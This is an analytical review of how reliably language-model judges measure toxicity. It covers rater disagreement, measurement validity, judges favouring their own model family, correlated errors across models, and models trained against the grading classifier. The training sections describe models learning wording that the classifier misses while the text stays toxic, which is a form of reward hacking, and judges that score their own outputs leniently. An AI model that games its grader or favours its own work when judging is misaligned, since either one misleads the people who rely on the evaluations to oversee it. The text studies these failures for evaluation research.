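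Of the annotators for RTP-LX, 54% described themselves as politically centrist, 22% as left-leaning and 5% as right-leaning. The researchers also gave them a common set of values to fall back on when in doubt. This makes ratings from different countries easier to compare, but some of the agreement between annotators may come from the guidance rather than their own reactions.

A majority vote discards information about how much the raters agreed. A comment that six out of ten people call toxic gets the same label as one that all ten call toxic. If a judge answers "no" to both, the usual scoring counts two equal errors, even though four people agreed with the judge on the first comment and nobody did on the second. Researchers can keep this information by publishing the share of raters who chose each answer and comparing it with the judge's probability of "yes".

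Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that even the share of raters who choose each answer can be misleading. Raters usually have to choose one answer, even if they think more than one is reasonable. Suppose four out of ten raters label the remark "That's rich, coming from you" as "toxic" and six label it "not toxic". The same answers would be recorded whether the six all think "toxic" is plainly wrong or all think either answer is fair and picked "not toxic" because they had to pick something. In the first case, 40% of the raters accept the label "toxic", and in the second case all of them do.

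In general, if a share $p$ of raters choose "toxic" and a share $\beta$ of the others would also accept it, the share who accept it is

$$p + \beta(1-p)$$

Suppose a platform removes a comment when at least half of raters accept that it is toxic. The minimum share of raters who must have chosen "toxic" for the comment to be removed falls from one half when $\beta = 0$ to one sixth when $\beta = 0.4$.

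Guerdan and colleagues tested what this does to the choice of a judge, using comments from Civil Comments and five models that are now old. Civil Comments doesn't record which other answers raters would have accepted, so they tried several values of $\beta$. The table shows how often two of the judges would make the same decision as people about whether to remove a comment:

| Assumed $\beta$ | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
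|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 55% | 84% |
| 0.4 | 42% | 100% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks first in every row on the usual check, agreement with the majority label, because the recorded answers are the same throughout. But Mistral Small makes more correct decisions once $\beta$ reaches 0.3.

Mistral Small was not necessarily a good judge. Its scores are what one would expect from a judge that flagged nearly every comment, which would look terrible if people accepted few comments as toxic and perfect if they accepted them all. The ranking therefore depends on how many comments the annotators would accept as toxic, which they were never asked. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual method picked judges that performed up to 31% worse than those picked by their own method.

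Their remedy is to let raters select every answer they consider reasonable, or to add a "maybe" option for texts that could go either way. In their simulations, one rating per text with a complete set of options was as good for choosing a judge as three ratings per text without it. This would also improve the corrections for a judge's errors, because methods like prediction-powered inference also treat a single human answer as the truth.

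### Is agreement enough?

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a position paper by Khaoula Chehbouni and colleagues, argues that even good agreement with human labels doesn't make a judge valid. The argument comes from measurement theory, a branch of the social sciences concerned with measuring abstract ideas such as democracy or intelligence. Researchers start with a broad concept, settle on a precise definition, choose a procedure for scoring cases, and apply it to get the scores. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of guiding questions for people who use judges, says that for a measurement to be valid, its scores must be meaningfully interpretable in terms of the precise definition.

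Agreement between the model's verdicts and human labels is called convergent validity, which means that two measures of the same thing give similar results. It is good evidence that the model measures toxicity only if the human labels are valid. If annotators mostly reacted to swearing, a model that reacts to swearing will agree with them, and both will miss a polite threat.

Most comparisons of toxicity judges leave out evidence other than agreement with human judgement. A toxicity measure should cover every part of the definition, including threats as well as insults (content validity). It should not measure something else, such as how political a text is (discriminant validity). It should also predict the supposed effects of toxicity, such as people leaving a conversation (predictive validity). The false alarms on harmless political posts are a failure of discriminant validity, and a single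 agreement score doesn't reveal their cause.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* also shows how loosely researchers can compare judges with human annotators. Its example is SummEval, a collection of summaries that people rated for fluency and other qualities. The original annotators rated five summaries side by side on a scale from 1 to 5. Later studies had judges rate summaries one at a time or in pairs, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and only one of three used the original definition of fluency. Toxicity studies have the same mismatch when a judge gets Perspective's published definition but is graded against annotators who had the somewhat wider one. Some of the disagreement then comes from the difference in definitions rather than the judge's ability. *Can LLMs Recognize Toxicity?* (Koh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) proposed a toxicity metric built on an explicit definition. Comparing such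 a metric with human labels makes sense only if the annotators used the same definition.

Chen and colleagues tested validity more directly by making small edits to texts and checking whether judges responded. Human annotators first confirmed which edits changed the meaning in the relevant way. Seven judges, tested across four domains, scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict after irrelevant edits, but only 0.319 for responding to relevant ones. They tended to detect edits that made a claim cover more cases and to miss edits that made it more forceful. If toxicity judges behave similarly, they would detect a change from "some of them are liars" to "all of them are liars", but often miss one from "they may be liars" to "they are certainly liars". High agreement on an ordinary sample could hide this weakness, because few texts in such a sample are close variants of each other.

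Researchers have nothing better than human judgement to compare the model's verdicts with, because no laboratory test can detect toxicity in a sentence. Human labels are also better evidence of toxicity than of most other properties, because Jigsaw defines a toxic comment partly by how people would respond to it. A factual claim, by contrast, can be false even if everybody believes it. A model that disagrees with nearly everyone about which remarks are insulting is wrong in a fairly strong sense.

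This reply is partly convincing. Agreement with people is necessary, and a judge that fails that test can be rejected without further tests. But the reply also supports asking the right people, giving them the same definition as the judge, and recording their disagreements, which many of the available datasets don't do. Testing small edits as well would take little extra work. A researcher could take 100 model outputs, write a harmless variant and a slightly more hostile variant of each, and have people and the judge rate all 300 texts. If people rate the hostile variants as more toxic than the originals and the judge doesn't, the judge has missed a difference that could easily go unnoticed in its overall agreement score.

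## Can one model fairly grade another?

A judge can agree well with people on a benchmark and still grade a particular model inaccurately, if its mistakes depend on which model wrote the text. Toxicity researchers have met this problem before, because developers used Perspective to help build many of the models it later graded.

### How Perspective came to grade its own work

Hartmann and colleagues describe how developers, before training a language model, scored web text with Perspective and dropped whatever it flagged. Google and DeepMind report doing this, and Cohere used a related method. Perspective flagged African-American English, reclaimed slurs and LGBTQIA+ content too often, so the filter removed more of these than of other text. The resulting models had less chance to learn how those communities write.

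Researchers also used Perspective's scores as training labels for new toxicity classifiers and for methods that steer a language model away from toxic wording. They then tested the resulting systems with Perspective, or on benchmarks labelled by Perspective, so the tests counted Perspective's mistakes as correct when a system had copied them.

Suppose a collection contains 1,000 toxic documents and Perspective detects 800. Filtering removes those 800 and leaves the 200 that Perspective missed. If a model learns from the remaining documents and writes the same kind of toxic text, Perspective will miss that too. Its scores will indicate that filtering removed all of the toxicity, although a fifth of the toxic documents are still in the collection.

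Hartmann and colleagues based their account of this loop on the papers they surveyed and didn't measure how far it distorted published results. Welbl and colleagues broke the loop by having people rate the outputs of their filtered models.

All of these steps can recur with a judge. Developers can use a language model to filter training data, as Cheruvu and colleagues did, to label or write training examples, to reward a model during training, and to grade the result. Unlike Perspective, which never wrote any text, a judge can also grade text it wrote itself.

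Hartmann and colleagues conclude that an instrument must be independent of what it evaluates. Independence can fail in at least four ways, and "circularity" is a common name for all of them:

- The judge grades text that it wrote itself or that a model from its own family wrote, as when Llama3-8B-instruct labelled the continuations of Llama3-8B.
- The judge and the graded model learned from much the same data, so neither recognises certain kinds of toxicity.
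- Developers train a model against the judge, or use the judge's scores to choose among versions of the model.
- Researchers check the judge against labels that another model produced.

These problems need different remedies. For example, switching to another company's judge stops a model from grading its own text, but doesn't help if developers then train the model against the new judge.

### Grading the family

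Suppose models A and B each write 100 toxic texts in 1,000, and the judge belongs to A's family. The judge misses 30% of A's toxic texts and 10% of B's. Ignoring false alarms, the measured toxic rate is 7% for A and 9% for B, although the true rate is 10% for both. A would have to write about 129 toxic texts in 1,000 to get about the same measured rate as B.

A lenient judge may also raise fewer false alarms, which affects the measured rates more than missed toxic texts do when toxicity is rare. Suppose both models have a true rate of 2%, and the judge wrongly flags 4% of A's harmless texts and 5% of B's. The measured rates are then 5.3% and 6.7%. Missed toxic texts account for 0.4 points of that gap, and false alarms for the rest.

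Most research on self-preference has used pairwise comparisons, in which a judge picks the better of two answers. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) links self-preference in comparisons of news summaries to a model's ability to recognise its own writing. In one series of results, a model trained on two examples of the recognition task scored 0.63 for recognition and 0.62 for self-preference. After training on 500 examples, it scored about 0.90 on both.

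A model may also prefer its own answer because it is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with verifiable answers to separate the two explanations, and found that much of the self-preference among strong models was justified. Harmful self-preference, where a judge picks its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on tasks the judge itself did badly.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, doubt that even all of the harmful self-preference is real. A judge that can't solve a problem may be guessing, and will then pick its own wrong answer fairly often by chance. To test this, they replaced the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model and counted only the difference as self-preference. About half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. On a set of general requests,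 Qwen2.5-0.5B had chosen its own inferior answers 50% of the time, but the corrected effect was zero, so it was mostly guessing. Qwen2.5-32B had done so only 22% of the time, but 12 percentage points remained after the correction, which indicates a real bias.

Nobody computes a toxic rate from pairwise comparisons, however. The closest evidence comes from Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, who studied yes-or-no verdicts. Twelve models answered prompts and then judged whether each answer met specific criteria, such as containing no commas. A program could check the true result. Let $O(J,G)$ be the share of criteria failed by model $G$ that judge $J$ wrongly marks as met. The measure of self-preference is

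$$\frac{O(J,J)}{\text{average of } O(J,G) \text{ over models } G \text{ from other families}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The judge in the example above misses 30% of one family's toxic texts and 10% of another's. Missing a toxic text is much like missing a broken rule, so this judge has a ratio of 3.

On simple instructions like the one about commas, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the effect was statistically clear for only two. The larger of those two ratios was Qwen 3 235B's, at 1.3. At that ratio, a judge that missed 10% of B's toxic texts would miss 13% of A's, and the measured rates would be 8.7% for A and 9.0% for B. The ratios varied much more on programming tasks, from 0.83 to GPT-5's 20. GPT-5's verdicts there were 97% correct, so its ratio is a large multiple of a small error rate. Its ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups when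 tasks were sorted by difficulty.

The study also covered medical conversations, where many criteria are subjective. After an adjustment for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself between four and five points too many out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11. Llama 4 Maverick graded its own answers more harshly than others'. Criteria that lower a model's score when met increased self-preference. This is a concern for toxicity grading, because "Is this text toxic?" is such a criterion.

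Pombal and colleagues found much less self-preference in yes-or-no verdicts than in pairwise comparisons. A toxic rate based on yes-or-no verdicts is therefore probably less affected by this bias than a leaderboard built on pairwise comparisons, though they did not test toxicity.

Hiding which model wrote each answer and having the judge reason for longer both seem to do little to prevent self-preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank medical answers, including their own, and every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the names is no protection. Longer reasoning reduced harmful self-preference in the 2025 study of verifiable tasks, but Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence of this, and Pombal and colleagues found no benefit on simple instructions.

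### A premium of 0.99

In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) used a crossed design, in which every judge grades every model. GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each scored 3,000 replies to users in mental-health, companionship and coaching conversations, with 1,000 replies from each judge's model family. The main score runs from 0 to 5 and combines six ratings of psychological safety, such as how well a reply handles a crisis. Gemini gave its own family's replies an average of 4.14, compared with 3.16 from the other two judges, a reported premium of 0.99. GPT and Claude both scored their own family's replies 0.12 lower than the other judges did.

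Gemini's 0.99 reflects both favouritism and general leniency. Its average score over all the replies was 4.56, against 4.05 for GPT and 3.67 for Claude. These averages imply that Gemini also scored the other two families' replies about 0.56 higher than the other judges did, which leaves about 0.4 specific to its own family. After the same adjustment, Claude favoured its own family by nearly 0.8, because it scored other families' replies about 0.9 lower than the other judges did but its own only 0.12 lower. GPT's adjusted figure stays close to zero.

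Some of this may reflect different style preferences, since Claude gave Gemini's gentle style an average score of only 2.68. But a model's preference for its own style would still distort a comparison between models.

*MHSafeEval* (2026) looked for favouritism in yes-or-no labels of harm and reported none. Its two judges, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, agreed on 60% of the replies from a GPT model and 62% of those from a Gemini model. But on replies from five of the eight models, they agreed only about half the time, as random guesses would, and a judge's bias is hard to detect in labels that noisy. Comparing how often each judge flags each model family would also be more informative than comparing agreement rates, because two judges can disagree often without either favouring a family.

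### Shared blind spots

Models from different companies learn from many of the same web pages and make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same developer were more likely to agree, but so were more accurate models, even when their developers differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, chose the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

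The effect seems to persist. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

If a judge would have made the same mistake, it marks the mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether similarity matters beyond the family. Nine judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on answers to 8,707 hard questions without seeing the solutions. The similarity of two models was

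$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models agree, computed from the probabilities they give to each option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. Like Krippendorff's alpha, this measure corrects for chance agreement.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy (partial correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65). Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the smaller Qwen scored 41%. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

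These studies concern factual questions, and the results could differ for toxicity. But the seven language models in Yue's study shared a tendency to raise false alarms over words such as "you". A shared failure to flag toxic text is harder to discover. If condescension towards some group is common in every company's training data, a model may write it and judges from several companies may all fail to flag it. Only people who read texts that no judge had flagged could then notice the problem.

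A model can also resemble a judge because it learned from the judge's writing. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that a judge favours models trained on data that it or a related model wrote. For instance, a developer might train a chatbot on polite replies written by GPT and then have GPT grade it. The chatbot's name wouldn't show that it had learned from GPT.

### Training against the grader

A trained model can share a grader's errors by accident, but it can also learn to exploit them. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, relates this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

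Suppose a model writes 1,000 texts, of which 100 are toxic, and a classifier flags 80 of the toxic ones. Developers then train the model to avoid being flagged, and the number of flags falls from 80 to 5. Of the 75 texts no longer flagged, 60 have become harmless and 15 are still toxic but use wording that the classifier misses. With the 20 that it missed from the start and the 5 that it still flags, 40 toxic texts remain. Toxicity has fallen by 60%, but the number of flags has fallen by 94%.

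Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, carried out training of this kind on purpose. They were testing LinEAS, a steering method that adjusts many layers of a model together, and they wanted a very strong rival for it. They therefore trained each model by reinforcement learning, in which outputs with a higher reward become more likely, and took the reward from the same RoBERTa classifier that would later grade every method. The table shows the percentage of outputs that this classifier flagged on 2,546 prompts designed to provoke toxic text:

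| Model | Unchanged | LinEAS | Trained against the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 23.1 | 12.7 | 7.9 |
| Gemma2-2B | 13.4 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 18.6 | 12.1 | 5.1 |
| Qwen-7B | 25.2 | 15.4 | 6.6 |

Training against the classifier gave the lowest toxicity rate for every model in the table. It didn't make the models' output nonsensical, since Qwen-7B's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell only from 74.3% to 74.1%. On ordinary prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, the training had a much smaller advantage over LinEAS, and with two of the models it had none.

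It is unclear how much of the extra reduction is real, because no second grader or human rater checked it. The rival method also took about ten times as much computing time as LinEAS, which may have helped it. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues acknowledged the advantage and used the method only as a demanding comparison for their own. *DART* (2026) includes the same set-up with less emphasis. In that paper, a comparison method penalises a model during training with scores from the classifier that also measures its toxicity.

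*Dr. Post-Training* (2026) trained models on rewards from one hate-speech classifier, then graded their outputs with that classifier and, as a check, three others. Methods that curated what the model learned from the reward beat ordinary reinforcement learning by a wide margin under all four, so the main result did not depend on the grader. But the size of the effect did, with one method reducing toxicity about fourfold according to one classifier and about tenfold according to two others. Those two were both trained on Jigsaw's comments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

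Choosing among finished models by a judge's scores is a milder version of the same problem. If developers test 20 versions and release the one with the lowest toxic rate, they will tend to pick one that is fairly harmless and also benefits from that judge's errors. Scoring a fresh sample of outputs removes any advantage that came from chance in the first sample, but a version whose toxic texts the judge systematically misses will keep its low rate.

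### When the answer key comes from a model

Researchers often test a new judge against labels from an established one. Suppose both judges catch the same 80 of 100 texts that humans labeled toxic and miss the other 20. The new judge's recall is then 100% against the established judge's labels but 80% against the human labels. Schick and colleagues' early results have this weakness because the researchers counted agreement with Perspective as accuracy.

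Keeman and Keeman ran into the problem when they trained a small judge. They combined the scores of their three large judges, giving more weight to whichever judge came closer to a psychologist on each kind of rating, with some adjustments for the psychologist's own leanings. They then trained the small judge on the combined scores. They claim that it grades more faithfully than any single large judge, but acknowledge that this is true by construction, because they measured faithfulness against those same combined scores. They excluded 173 replies rated by the psychologist from the training data, which allows a fairer test, but those ratings come from one person, who also helped design the scale.

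Reference labels made by models can also hide self-preference. For the medical conversations, Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges as the reference labels. Each model family had a member among the five, so the labels included part of each family's bias, and the reported self-preference is probably too low.

### Three replies

Defenders of model judges can reply that recognising toxicity is easier than avoiding it. A chatbot has to avoid toxic wording throughout a long conversation, perhaps with a user trying to provoke it, while a judge only has to answer one question about a finished text. GPT-4 wrote toxic text when Wang and colleagues instructed it to be rude, but there is no reason to think it would have failed to recognise that text as toxic.

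This is a good answer for toxicity that a model produces by accident or under pressure. It doesn't cover remarks that the model has learned to treat as normal, because a judge with the same training will treat them as normal too. This is consistent with the finding that harmful self-preference persists where the judge itself performs badly, although that finding comes from pairwise comparisons on other tasks.

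The usual remedy for self-preference is to use a judge from an unrelated model family. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one family for judging and keeping it out of the systems under test, but adds that the bias may remain because the training data overlap. It is also hard to know which models are unrelated when companies don't disclose their training data.

A panel with judges from several families limits the influence of any one judge. In Pombal and colleagues' study, the majority vote of five judges from five families reduced self-preference without removing it, and the quality of the judges mattered more than the variety of families. The effect of a biased judge also depends on how the panel combines its judgments. If one of three judges adds 0.99 to its own family's score, averaging the three scores raises that family's result by 0.33. In a majority vote on yes-or-no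 labels, the biased judge would have no effect whenever the other two agreed.

Voting can't remove mistakes that most of the panel makes. In the test on Colombian law, the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Hossain and colleagues found that ten open judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Two Qwen judges trained in the same way from different random starting points made errors that were more alike (a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39) than those of different models (0.24 on average).

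Mixed panels can still be useful if people check them. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) took a majority vote of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on whether answers were harmful. People then labelled 100 answers from each language that the panel had called harmful and 100 that it had called harmless, and agreed with about 94% of the panel's labels. That is reassuring about individual labels, but less so about the overall rate of harmful answers. If a panel flagged 5% of a model's answers as harmful, and 6% of both its "harmful" and "harmless" labels were wrong, the true rate would be 10.4%, made up of the 4.7% it flagged correctly and the 5.7% it missed.

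The most complete solution is to collect human labels for each model under test. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for every combination of judge and model. Corrections for misclassification can then use the right error rates. This deals with both favouritism and shared blind spots, as long as the human labellers recognise the toxicity that the models miss. The newest models require the most labelling, since there may be no stronger model to judge them. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction can reduce the human labels needed by more than half.

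The labels also go out of date when developers train a model against the judge. In the example with 100 toxic texts, the classifier caught 80% of them before training, but only 5 of the 40 toxic texts (12.5%) in the model's outputs afterwards. A researcher who divided the 5 flags by the old 80% rate would estimate about 6 toxic texts in 1,000 instead of 40. The researcher would need new labels on the trained model's outputs, including those the classifier didn't flag, to find the other 34.
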